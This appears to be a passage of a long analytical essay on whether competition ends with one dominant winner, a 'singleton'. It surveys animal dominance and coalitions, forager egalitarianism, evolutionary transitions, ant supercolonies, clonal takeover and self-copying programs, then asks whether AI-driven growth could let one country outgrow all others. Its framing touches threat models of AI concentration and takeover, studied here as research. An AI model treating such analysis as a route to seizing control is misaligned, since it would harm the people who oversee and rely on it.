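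The opposite theory is that dominants control subordinates by threatening to evict them. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, tested this in banded mongooses, whose subordinate females breed regularly. Dominant females were worse off when subordinates bred, and they responded by evicting many of them at once. But the study found no evidence that subordinates refrained from breeding to avoid eviction. The dominants could punish other females but not direct them, which meets the test of exclusion better than the test of control.

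### Coalitions against the strongest

An animal that can beat every other member of its group one at a time may still lose to two together. From the mid-1970s, the primatologist Frans de Waal studied three male chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands. Luit displaced the oldest, Yeroen, in 1976. Yeroen then backed the youngest, Nikkie, who became the top male the next year even though Luit was stronger. Nikkie depended on this support and had to tolerate Yeroen mating with the females. When the alliance broke down in 1980, Luit took over, but after about ten weeks the other two attacked him together at night, and he died of his wounds.

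Zoo chimpanzees can't leave, which may have made the struggle more violent. But in 1983, Toshisada Nishida reported a similar three-way relationship among wild chimpanzees in Tanzania's Mahale Mountains. An older male who could no longer become dominant repeatedly switched his support between two stronger rivals, and the one he supported tended to win.

Fighting ability can still matter for rank. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, Richard Wrangham describes one-on-one combat as the usual way for a male chimpanzee to reach the top. In bonobos, by contrast, the top male usually owes his rank to his mother's support and may not dominate the top female.

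Chimpanzee coalitions usually replace one top male with another. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in the 1990s that human hunter-gatherers instead kept the position empty. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members of a band jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* lists their methods, which range from ridicule and shunning to exile and execution. When a Ju/'hoansi hunter in the Kalahari brings back a large animal, his companions complain about how thin it is. Richard Lee's informants told him that they did this to keep successful men from becoming arrogant. Weapons also help prevent dominance, because a weak man with a poisoned arrow can kill a strong one in his sleep.

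The main criticism of Boehm's account concerns the evidence that people lived this way for most of their history. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* notes that this evidence comes mainly from comparing present-day foragers with farmers. Present-day foragers may be unrepresentative of earlier ones, because farmers and herders took over most of the richer land. The archaeology of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America shows marked inequality, including slavery, in societies that lived from fishing and gathering. *Whither dominance* adds that behaviour leaves few fossils, and cites Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki's argument that recent prehistory contained many kinds of society.

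Equality within a band also has limits. The Hadza of Tanzania discourage boasting and share food widely, but men with better reputations as hunters had younger wives, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* argues that men can be equal to one another because they deter each other, even while women are severely subordinated.

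The criticism weakens Boehm's claim about prehistory more than his claim about the mechanism. Bands that restrain would-be rulers do exist, so a coalition of weaker members can hold down stronger ones for long periods. Such a coalition has some of a singleton's powers on a very small scale, since it blocks internal challenges and enforces a few rules. Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be a group as well as an individual. But the coalition acts together mainly when someone threatens its members, and it has no authority over the next band.

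### Does control shrink as groups grow?

A dominant animal probably finds it harder to control a group of thirty than a group of four. If it wins 95% of its fights, it has an 86% chance of beating three challengers in a row, but only a 23% chance of beating 29. The number of possible two-member coalitions against it rises even faster, from 3 in a group of four to 406 in a group of thirty. But animals that have already lost to it may not dare to challenge it again, so the real risk of defeat grows more slowly than these figures.

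A chick also gains less from aggression in a larger brood. If chicks share food equally, killing one sibling doubles the survivor's share in a brood of two but raises each survivor's share by only a quarter in a brood of five. Redondo and colleagues compared 65 species of hawks, eagles and their relatives and found more intense aggression in those with smaller clutches. They attribute this mainly to a slow way of life, in which long-lived parents put less effort into each brood, so small clutch size may not be the direct cause.

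In contrast, the model in *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* predicts that smaller groups are more equal. Among humans, forager bands of 20 to 30 people often have no ruler, whereas chiefs and kings are common in societies of hundreds or thousands, where it is harder for everyone to decide together. Large numbers can make it harder for a leader to watch subordinates, but also harder for subordinates to act together.

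Size therefore seems to limit control through other people less than it limits personal control, which depends on the leader's own strength and presence. Several limits on personal control come from having an animal's body. A dominant meerkat can be in only one place at a time, so she can't watch every female who might meet a roving male. She has to eat and sleep, and she risks injury whenever she fights. She can live for up to 12 years, and dominant males live about half as long. When a dominant animal dies, its strength and experience are lost, and others usually compete to replace it. This last limit is weaker in some species. A spotted hyena's daughters, for example, usually rank just below her because she and her allies support them.

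Other limits would apply to a leader without a body. Rivals can combine, subordinates can hide what they do, and a leader who needs their work has to leave them better off than they would be elsewhere. Human rulers have extended their reach with officials, soldiers, written records and inherited offices, but all of these depend on other people cooperating. David Hume observed in 1741 that although a sultan might drive his subjects like animals, his guards had to be willing to follow him. Roman emperors ruled from Britain to Syria, but their own bodyguards, the Praetorian Guard, killed several of them.

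## How do competing units become one organism or colony?

The distant ancestors of an animal's cells lived separately and competed for food, but at some point such rivals became parts of a single organism. The cells of an animal now have little to gain from turning on one another, because nearly all can pass on their genes only through their body's eggs or sperm.

Biologists use the term "major transition" for an event in which units that once reproduced independently come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The term comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), in which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that life has become more complex through a short series of these events. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into the larger cells of plants and animals, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. Their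 list also included changes in how organisms pass on information, such as the origins of the genetic code and human language. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* covers only the events that produced a new kind of individual, and its standard examples are the complex cell, the many-celled body and the insect colony.

### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, as cells do when they divide without separating. In an egalitarian transition, partners of different kinds join. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, which releases energy in the cells of animals and plants and descends from a bacterium that another cell took in well over a billion years ago.

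According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, relatives first benefit from economies of scale. For example, a clump of cells may be too big for a predator to swallow. Partners of different kinds benefit because each can do something the other can't.

Only relatives can afford to give up reproduction entirely. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained why in 1964, with the rule that natural selection favours helping when

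rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose a helper gives up two offspring so that a relative can raise three more. Between members of a clone, r is 1, so rb is 3 and helping spreads. Between full siblings, r is 0.5, so rb is only 1.5 and helping dies out. The sibling would have to gain more than four offspring for helping to spread. Between strangers, r is 0 and no gain is large enough. Mitochondria are not related to their host cells, so both partners have kept reproducing and both have to benefit directly from the union.

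### What keeps a whole together

Most animals grow from a single cell, the fertilised egg. If a body grew from ten unrelated cells that contributed equally, the average relatedness among its cells would be about 0.1. When a body grows from one cell, the relatedness is 1. New mutations make the cells slightly different as the body grows, but the next generation starts from one cell again. If a mutation that makes cells divide selfishly gets into an egg, every cell in the resulting body will carry it. That body will probably fail, and the mutation will disappear with it.

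Insect colonies can have a similar bottleneck. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with permanently sterile workers evolved only where a single female founded the colony after mating with one male and never mated again. A worker's siblings are then as closely related to her, on average, as her own offspring would be, so she passes on more of her genes by helping if she can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring.

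Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. A mutant skin cell may still multiply at the body's expense and leave millions of descendants, but they all die with the animal, so the advantage is short-lived. A honeybee colony has a similar division between the queen, who lays nearly all the eggs, and the workers, who can't mate.

Cooperation between unrelated partners can't rely on kinship, so it depends more on whether they share a fate. A bacterium that can spread from host to host may do well by multiplying fast and killing each one. If it can pass only from a host to the host's offspring, killing the host also ends its own line. Mitochondria are in this position because eggs carry them into the next generation. Sperm and pollen normally don't, so what benefits mitochondria can differ from what benefits the rest of the cell. Some plants have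 mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which doesn't reduce the mitochondria's transmission and can leave more resources for seeds.

### Bees that eat one another's eggs

Members with different interests can also stop one another from pursuing those interests, which biologists call policing. Policing makes a large difference in honeybees. A queen mates with about ten males, so her workers are related to one another by only about 0.3. The workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males.

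Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how many workers should lay if nothing stopped them. Suppose a colony has e workers that lay eggs and w that do the work. On the scale they use for large colonies, a worker's own son counts as 1, while a sister or a nephew counts as r, the relatedness among workers. A worker who switches to laying replaces a fraction 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, a gain of 1 − r each. She also reduces the colony's output of both sexes by a fraction 1/w. The gain and the loss balance when

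(1 − r)/e = 2r/w,

which means that a fraction (1 − r)/(1 + r) of the workers should lay.

The predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen has mated once (r = 0.75) and 54% for honeybees. In a honeybee colony with a queen, only 0.01% to 0.1% actually do. Ratnieks and Wenseleers attribute the difference to policing. Workers eat other workers' eggs, so a worker gains very little by laying. When a colony permanently loses its queen, the policing stops and about 40% of the workers lay.

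*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective. In colonies without a queen, and therefore without policing, workers laid less in species where they were more closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. In colonies with a queen, more closely related workers laid more, but close relatives also tend to police one another less.

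Ten species is a small sample, and policing may not explain the whole jump to 40%. Losing a queen also removes her pheromones, which inhibit the workers' ovaries, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*.

Biologists also disagree about why policing evolved. With about ten fathers in a honeybee colony, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, which gives her a reason to eat other workers' eggs. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (2004) found no effect of relatedness on the proportion of males that were workers' sons across 50 species. Hammond and Keller gave more weight to the work a colony loses when workers lay eggs. But Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a larger analysis, of 90 species, that did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related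 to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to one another's. Relatedness still can't be the whole explanation, because European hornets police too, even though their queens usually mate only once.

Honeybee workers also control which larvae become queens, by deciding what each larva eats. About half of the females should become queens if the larvae controlled their own development, but only 0.01% do. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical closed cells, so the adults can't control their development this way. Up to 20% of the females become queens, and the workers kill the surplus.

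A honeybee colony is close to a superorganism, but it has no ruler. The queen who survives the duels lays the eggs, while the workers do most of the policing. The colony's unity also varies by activity. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* notes that members of an insect colony have little reason to conflict over foraging, but may conflict strongly over how to divide food between male and female brood.

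### Ant colonies without a size limit

A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of members, while the largest colonies of the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, have billions. These ant colonies are the largest known test of how far this kind of unity can extend.

Animals that recognise one another individually, such as chimpanzees, rarely form societies of more than about 100. Moffett (2012) explains in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant* that ants avoid this limit by recognising a shared chemical label. An ant accepts any other ant with the right odour, even if the two have never met. Argentine ant queens also stay in the colony where they hatched and move to new nests on foot with groups of workers. The colony can therefore keep growing until it runs out of suitable land or meets a strong competitor.

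People have accidentally carried these ants from South America to several other continents. For *Evolution of supercolonies* (2002), Giraud, Pedersen and Keller collected them from 33 places along about 6,000 km of coast between Italy and the Atlantic side of Spain. They then put pairs of workers from different places together in a vial for ten minutes. The ants belonged to two supercolonies, a main one and a smaller one in Catalonia. Workers from the same supercolony never attacked each other, however far apart their nests were. Encounters between workers from different supercolonies were fatal in 235 of 241 trials.

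The difference seems to be mainly genetic. Workers from the two supercolonies still killed each other after 18 months in the laboratory, by which time a new generation raised under the same conditions had replaced all the original workers. The main supercolony still existed in 2022, when researchers collected ants from it for *Pathogen evasion of social immunity*.

It also extends beyond Europe. Ants from the dominant supercolonies of Europe, Japan and California do not fight one another, according to *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva*. The Californian part covers about 1,000 km, from San Francisco to the Mexican border, but near San Diego it meets three rival colonies of the same species. Moffett reports that the borders there are only centimetres wide but run for kilometres, and fighting between two of the colonies kills more than a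 million ants a month. Contact makes the ants more hostile. *Contact between supercolonies elevates aggression in Argentine ants* (Thomas, Payne-Makris and Suarez, 2007) found that aggression fell again after the connections between colonies were cut.

The biologist Deborah Gordon denies that a supercolony functions as a single colony. Moffett replies that a society depends on its members recognising one another as members, so ants in distant nests don't need to interact. He is probably right about membership, but acting as one agent also requires coordination. In one study, many workers travelled at least 40 metres in three days, the furthest distance the researcher could measure. That is enough to mix neighbouring nests, but not to coordinate ants in Italy with ants in Spain. The supercolony has ended fighting across a huge area but cannot act as one agent there.

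It may not be stable either. Ants in the same nest are no more closely related than random members of the surrounding population, so their relatedness (r) is effectively 0 and the workers raise unrelated brood. Giraud and colleagues argued that a mutation that makes larvae develop into queens instead of workers should spread, because its carriers would reproduce while others did the work. They suggested that such colonies might be "doomed to failure".

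Giraud and colleagues thought that the ants had stopped fighting their neighbours only after reaching Europe. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, showed that colonies in Argentina have the same structure, with relatedness near zero, but are only 25 to 500 metres across. Their small size may explain how the system has lasted. If a mutation that makes queens selfish weakens a small colony, a neighbouring colony can take its land, and the mutation disappears with the colony. A supercolony that covers a long coastline has few neighbours to replace it, so selfish mutations can spread more easily. Pedersen and colleagues therefore expect very large supercolonies to be unstable over evolutionary time, though this is still only a prediction.

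Some local populations of Argentine ants have already collapsed. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* reports that the ants had disappeared from 40% of 150 sites in New Zealand, and that many of the other populations had shrunk to one or two nests. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants* reports that populations there survived for an average of 14.1 years, and that other ants seem to have recovered in formerly invaded parts of Auckland. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don’t last in New Zealand* says the researchers suspected a disease, which could spread easily among genetically similar ants, while *Evolution of prudent predation* argues that the ants depleted their prey. Neither explanation involves selfish queens, so the collapses are weak evidence for the predicted instability, but they show that belonging to a very large colony doesn't protect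 local populations.

### When the parts compete again

Animal bodies have stronger safeguards than ant supercolonies, but these can fail too. Cancer starts when a cell acquires mutations that let it divide when it shouldn't. Its descendants compete with other cells for space and food. Selection favours those that grow quickly, evade the immune system and don't respond to the signals that make damaged cells self-destruct. Cancer cells normally die with the body, but a few lineages have spread to other animals. One tumour that dogs pass on during mating comes from an animal that lived thousands of years ago, and Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting one another.

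Clones can also take over much of a tissue without destroying the body. *Clonal dynamics of haematopoiesis across the human lifespan* (Mitchell, Spencer Chapman and colleagues, 2022) studied this process in the stem cells that make blood. In young adults, many thousands of these cells contribute. After the age of 70, as few as 10 to 20 clones may produce 30–60% of the blood, according to *Clonal dynamics after allogeneic haematopoietic cell transplantation*. *Deciphering cell states and genealogies of human haematopoiesis* traced clones through mutations in mitochondrial DNA and also found a marked loss of diversity with age.

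The mutations that drive these clones usually arise between childhood and early adulthood, and the clones then grow slowly for decades. At a growth rate of 15% a year, one cell would have about 4,400 descendants after 60 years. Some of these clones raise the risk of leukaemia, but most still make working blood cells. The clones take up a larger share of the tissue but don't control the body, and several usually grow at once.

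The sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* lives in colonies whose members share blood vessels. Related colonies can fuse when they touch, and the stem cells that make eggs and sperm then travel between them. *Increased collective migration correlates with germline stem cell competition* reports that one genotype outcompetes the other and makes all the eggs and sperm of later generations, even if the colonies are separated. The ability to win is heritable, and the results are repeatable.

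A colony can win this contest even after its partner absorbs its body. *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism* describes absorbed colonies whose germ cells survive and take over some or all of the partner's gonads. *Stem Cells and Innate Immunity in Aquatic Invertebrates* describes breeding experiments in which complete takeover happened in only a few cases, so it may be less common than these accounts suggest. Colonies fuse only if they share a version of a recognition gene, so the winning and losing germ cells usually come from related colonies.

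Some workers of the Cape honeybee of South Africa have become parasites that spread between colonies. Over 99% of the unfertilised eggs that Cape workers lay develop into females, compared with less than 1% in other honeybees, so a worker can produce near-copies of herself without mating. Since 1990, the descendants of a single worker have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. These invaders produce pheromones like a queen's and lay eggs that the host workers don't remove. The colony loses its own queen and eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* reports that these invasions destroy thousands of colonies a year and that the clone now covers about 275,000 square kilometres.

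The members of this clone are almost as closely related as the cells of a body, but they destroy colonies rather than form lasting ones. Within a host colony, selection favours the workers that are best at reproducing, even though the colony needs workers that forage and feed the brood. So near-perfect relatedness is not enough to make a superorganism.

### Many wholes, competing again

These transitions ended much of the competition among the parts, but they produced many organisms and colonies, which then competed with one another. An oak's cells cooperate, but the oak competes with its neighbours for light. Honeybee workers police one another's eggs, but they also steal honey from other colonies.

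Natural selection can keep a body unified only because there are many bodies. Those whose cells cooperate badly leave fewer descendants, so selection removes the mutations responsible. An organism that eliminated all its competitors would lose one of the main forces that had kept it united. Its existing safeguards might suppress selfish cells for a while, but selection between bodies would no longer remove mutations that damaged them. The same problem may affect the largest Argentine ant supercolonies. A singleton would need another way to stay united, such as deliberate control over its members, or the close cooperation that the researcher Carl Shulman has argued might develop among copied minds.

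The merger that produced mitochondria seems to have succeeded only once, and every animal, plant and fungus descends from it. Their common ancestor gave rise to millions of competing species rather than one organism. An Argentine ant supercolony might be a single winner on a smaller scale. Moffett suggests that where researchers have found no colony boundaries, one supercolony may have arrived first or driven the others extinct. Even there, it would lack rivals only within its own species, and its distant nests couldn't act together.

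In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) compare human groups with multicellular organisms because both depend on division of labour, communication and shared success. But people still reproduce as individuals, and there have always been many human groups.

### Is the biosphere one organism?

The most ambitious possible exception comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which the British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. They proposed that living things regulate the Earth's temperature and chemistry in ways that keep it habitable. Lovelock sometimes described the planet as a single living organism, which would have no competitors.

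The Sun has become roughly 30% brighter since the Earth formed, yet the planet has had liquid water for most of that time. In the early 1980s, the biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection could not have produced a self-regulating planet, because planets don't reproduce. There was never a population of competing biospheres from which selection could remove the badly regulated ones.

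Lovelock and Andrew Watson replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb more sunlight and stay warmer, so they do best when the planet is cold, and their spread warms it. White daisies reflect more sunlight, so they do best when it is hot, and their spread cools it. The temperature stays fairly steady as the planet's sun becomes much brighter, even though the daisies are only competing for space.

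Daisyworld shows that life could regulate a planet without competition between planets, but not that it usually would. Lovelock and Watson chose traits that benefit the individual daisy and also correct the temperature. Other traits that benefit an organism could disrupt the climate, and oxygen from cyanobacteria may have caused an ice age. The Earth's long habitability is also weaker evidence of regulation than it seems, because we could not be here to observe it if the planet had become uninhabitable. Doolittle has since become more sympathetic to the Gaia hypothesis and has argued that selection could favour systems that last longer than others, even if they don't reproduce.

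Even if the biosphere regulates its temperature, it is not a singleton, because its members still compete with, infect and eat one another instead of acting as one. It has no rivals and uses all the resources that life uses only because it includes all life.

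## Do self-copying computer programs end with one winner?

Biologists have only one biosphere to study and can't restart it to see whether a different lineage would win. Researchers can run a similar experiment on a small scale, and restart it, with computer programs that copy themselves and compete for computer memory.

Self-copying programs are a useful test because they fall between organisms and other kinds of agent. A program can copy itself exactly, without a mate or a long childhood, and it has no body that needs food and sleep. It therefore avoids some of the limits that stop a dominant meerkat from controlling her group. But memory and processor time are scarce, and some programs copy themselves faster than others, so natural selection still applies.

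### Parasites in a computer's memory

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory usually held 60,000 instructions. Processor time played the role of energy, and memory that of space. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the processors took turns. Each program also owned a block of memory that no other program could write to, but any program could read or run another's code. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors.

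Ray started each run with one program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their positions to get its length, and reserved a block of memory that long. It then ran a copying routine that transferred its instructions into the block one at a time, and released the copy as a separate program. About 375 of these programs filled the memory. Ray set the copying to make one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so roughly 3–8% of the ancestor's copies contained a mistake.

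One of these mistakes could create a parasite. If a certain bit flipped, the marker for the copying routine became identical to the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but could search nearby memory for another program's copying routine and run that.

Where Ray's rules favoured short programs, the parasites had an advantage over their hosts, but only while hosts were common. When hosts became rare, most parasites couldn't find a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the reaper deleted the parasites sooner and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

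Neither the hosts nor the parasites kept their advantage permanently. Some hosts with 79 instructions resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods, but then a parasite with 51 instructions evolved that could use them. Ray called another kind of host a hyper-parasite. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with its own, and the processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and dominated the whole memory.

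The hyper-parasites were now closely related, and some of their descendants came to depend on one another. These programs had just 61 instructions and could reproduce only next to a similar program, which passed control back to them at the right moment. As in Eigen and Schuster's hypercycles, cooperation exposed the winners to parasites. Cheaters with as few as 27 instructions invaded by sitting between two cooperating programs and intercepting control as it passed from one to the other.

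Ray tested the effect of parasites on diversity by turning off mutation and starting with hosts of 20 sizes. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite, 16 remained, including the parasite. He describes only one run of each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the effect resembles that of the starfish on Paine's shore.

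Even without parasites, one host didn't always eliminate another. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions settled into a stable cycle, but a 93-instruction program competing with the 79-instruction one died out after about 6 million executed instructions. In Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, one or two program sizes often dominated for long periods. These periods all eventually ended, sometimes in a chaotic phase when no size was dominant.

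### One resource or nine

Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. According to *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, researchers used it for seven years with only one niche. The reward for an operation did not fall as more programs performed it, so a program gained no advantage from performing operations that few others did. In 2002, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria described a version in which programs could use up the rewards.

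*Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004) used that version to test how the supply of resources affects the number of species. Each population had 3,000 programs, all descended from one that could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine rewarded operations. Each operation drew on its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate. All programs also received a small basic supply of energy. The researchers varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude, with 25 runs at each rate, and counted clusters of closely related programs as species.

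At the lowest inflow, performing the operations used more energy than the rewards provided. The dominant programs lived on the basic energy that every program received, and the population didn't split into lasting species. At intermediate inflows, as many as six species evolved and coexisted, even though the programs were well mixed and had no predators or parasites. At the highest inflow, the resources were practically unlimited, and one species took over because it copied itself fastest.

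These results fit Tilman's rule quite well, since the number of species never exceeded the nine resources that Chow's group supplied. When these resources were so plentiful that programs competed only for the 3,000 places, the fastest copier won. The researchers turned off mutation in an example with six species and found that species could increase from low numbers, which is Chesson's criterion for stable coexistence.

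Diversity lasted longer than individual species did. A new species sometimes displaced two existing ones, though the number of species often recovered later. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) followed Avida communities over thousands of generations and found no significant long-term loss of diversity. The BEACON Center, an evolution research centre, describes a comparison in which the species present after about 60,000 generations differed drastically from those present after another 60,000. Species could therefore be replaced even when the number of niches stayed stable.

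### Copiers that no one wrote

Ray and Chow's group both started with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, their system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the halves. The programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but the rules did not reward copying. Even so, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

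Once a copier became established, it took over quickly. In a well-mixed memory of n programs, it typically filled at least half of the space in about log n rounds. A program that started as one copy and doubled every round would fill half of a memory of 131,072 programs in 16 rounds. On a flat grid, where programs interacted only with near neighbours, copiers spread outwards in a wave. The time they needed to take over was proportional to the length of the grid's side, and their numbers grew roughly as the square of time, as in Kamimura and Kaneko's simulated clusters of molecules.

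A copier could easily disappear while still rare. When Agüera y Arcas's group put one hand-written copier into a random memory, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. A partner could overwrite the first copy before it reproduced, or mutations could destroy it. As in the Moran process, a single newcomer could fail even if it had an advantage.

The 2024 study detected copiers only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for individual copiers and found that copiers appear and take over for different reasons. In the interacting system, the researchers checked an average of about 5 million programs before finding a copier. When they generated programs at random, with valid instructions making up about half of the bytes, they needed only about 450,000. This weakens the earlier study's claim that copiers arise mainly because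 programs modify one another. But takeover did require interaction. When the researchers blocked some kinds of copying between programs, self-copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

The first copier to spread didn't always stay dominant. In one run that Agüera y Arcas's group traced in detail, stray zeros disrupted the first copier, and a different family later took over. In another system, which used the instructions of a real processor, the Z80, several variants of an early copier coexisted on a grid until programs that copied memory more efficiently replaced them all. In a third system, one copier filled the grid and its descendants diverged into several competing types.

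These later stages look like the successive takeovers and new niches in Lenski's flasks, but the evidence for them is much weaker. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe them mostly through individual runs and call their evidence anecdotal. Their results show that diversity can return after a takeover, but not how often it does.

### Champions of Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors share a memory and try to make one another crash. The last one running wins. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote and modified the warriors, and a separate program tested them and chose which to keep. Some warriors copy themselves as a tactic, but they don't evolve through their own reproduction as Tierra's programs do.

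Each of the 96 main runs started with a different warrior written by a person. In the first round, the system evolved a new warrior to defeat it. In every later round, it evolved another to do well against the previous champions, which no longer changed. The memory had 8,000 addresses, and a battle lasted up to 80,000 steps. During each round, the system kept the best warrior for each combination of the number of parallel processes started and the amount of memory used. The champions were worse when the system didn't preserve diversity in this way.

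Kumar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether separate runs would arrive at the same strategy. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution. Over successive rounds, the champions defeated or tied with more of these opponents. The champions' patterns of wins and losses also became more alike across the 96 runs, but their code did not.

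This is better evidence for many programs with increasingly similar behaviour than for one general strategy. The convergence was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs. They estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Even a strong warrior they chose as an example lost to about 15% of the human-written warriors. They measured the similarity of code using a language model's numerical summary of the text, which may miss similarities in how two programs work.

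Champions could also form rock-paper-scissors cycles. When each new warrior faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of cycles fell by 77%. Organisms rarely have to compete with their extinct predecessors, so testing warriors against older champions probably made a general strategy more likely than it would be in an ecosystem.

### Takeover without control

When copies of one program fill a computer's memory, that type has won, but no single copy controls the others. The copies still compete for space. In Tierra, a function called the reaper deletes existing programs to make room for new copies, even when the old programs are identical to the new ones. Each copy also runs separately, so the population is no more a single agent than a bloom of algae is.

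Tierra's hyper-parasites had limited control over other programs. A hyper-parasite could direct a parasite's processor, much as the liver fluke directs the ant it infects, but only when the parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine. Hyper-parasites didn't coordinate with one another. The 61-instruction programs cooperated a little more, but only with their immediate neighbours, and they couldn't keep the cheaters out.

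Tierra's operating system is the part of it most like a singleton. It allocates memory and processor time, protects each program's block of memory, and selects which programs to delete, and no program can override it. But Ray gave it these powers when he wrote it, so it did not gain its position through competition.

Ray's rules also made it very hard for one program to become a ruler. A program had one processor and could write in at most two blocks of memory, its own and the one where it was building its offspring. It couldn't accumulate processors or seize a neighbour's block. No ruler emerged in Tierra, but these limits make that weak evidence about worlds where a successful agent can keep acquiring resources.

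The designers' other choices affected which programs won and whether any survived. Ray could favour short or long programs by changing how processor time depended on length. In two of his runs, programs grew much longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Both populations died out, probably because the programs could no longer copy themselves accurately.

In *Computational Life*, the programming language strongly affected whether self-copying programs arose. One language allowed a copier only one byte long, and copiers took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. In another, the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes, and no copier arose by itself in billions of executions. Yet when the researchers added one by hand, it often took over.

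In *Digital Red Queen*, the scoring rule rewarded warriors for outlasting their opponents, and each round produced a single champion. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether several strategies would coexist if they evolved together. Kumar and colleagues suggest a shared ecosystem of evolving programs as a next step.

These experiments are most informative when researchers change one condition at a time. Chow's group could get one species or six from the same ancestor by changing only the inflow of resources. This is strong evidence that the supply of resources affects how many competitors survive, but we can't infer from it which outcome is more likely outside the computer.

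## Which differences between organisms and AI systems matter most?

Programs in Tierra couldn't buy more hardware or plan ahead, but AI systems can make plans, and their earnings can pay for more computers. A developer can also run thousands of copies of one model at once. Some of these differences from organisms make a single winner more likely, while others favour lasting competition.

### Can a lead keep growing?

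In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. Economies now grow roughly exponentially, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size.

Advanced AI might change that by letting a country turn output into labour. Today even a rich country can't quickly raise more workers. If machines could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on machine workers, who would produce more output and so pay for still more workers. Davidson represents the result with

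Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y is a country's output, Y₀ is its output at the start, and k is the same for every country. This is the growth law with p = 2, so a country's growth rate is kY and rises with its size.

Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they grow at 3% and 2% a year at first.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
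|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, as Davidson acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that growth would follow such a curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if the time each pass through the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Ord thinks acceleration would probably end when the loop can't get any shorter. He is writing about AI systems that improve AI systems, but a loop that includes building factories also takes time.

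A limit on growth wouldn't necessarily keep the follower from falling far behind. In the example, the leader reaches any given growth rate about 17 years before the follower does, and it pulls away during that time. If neither country could grow faster than 6% a year, the leader would end up about 2.7 times the follower's size. With a limit of 30%, it would end up about 150 times as large.

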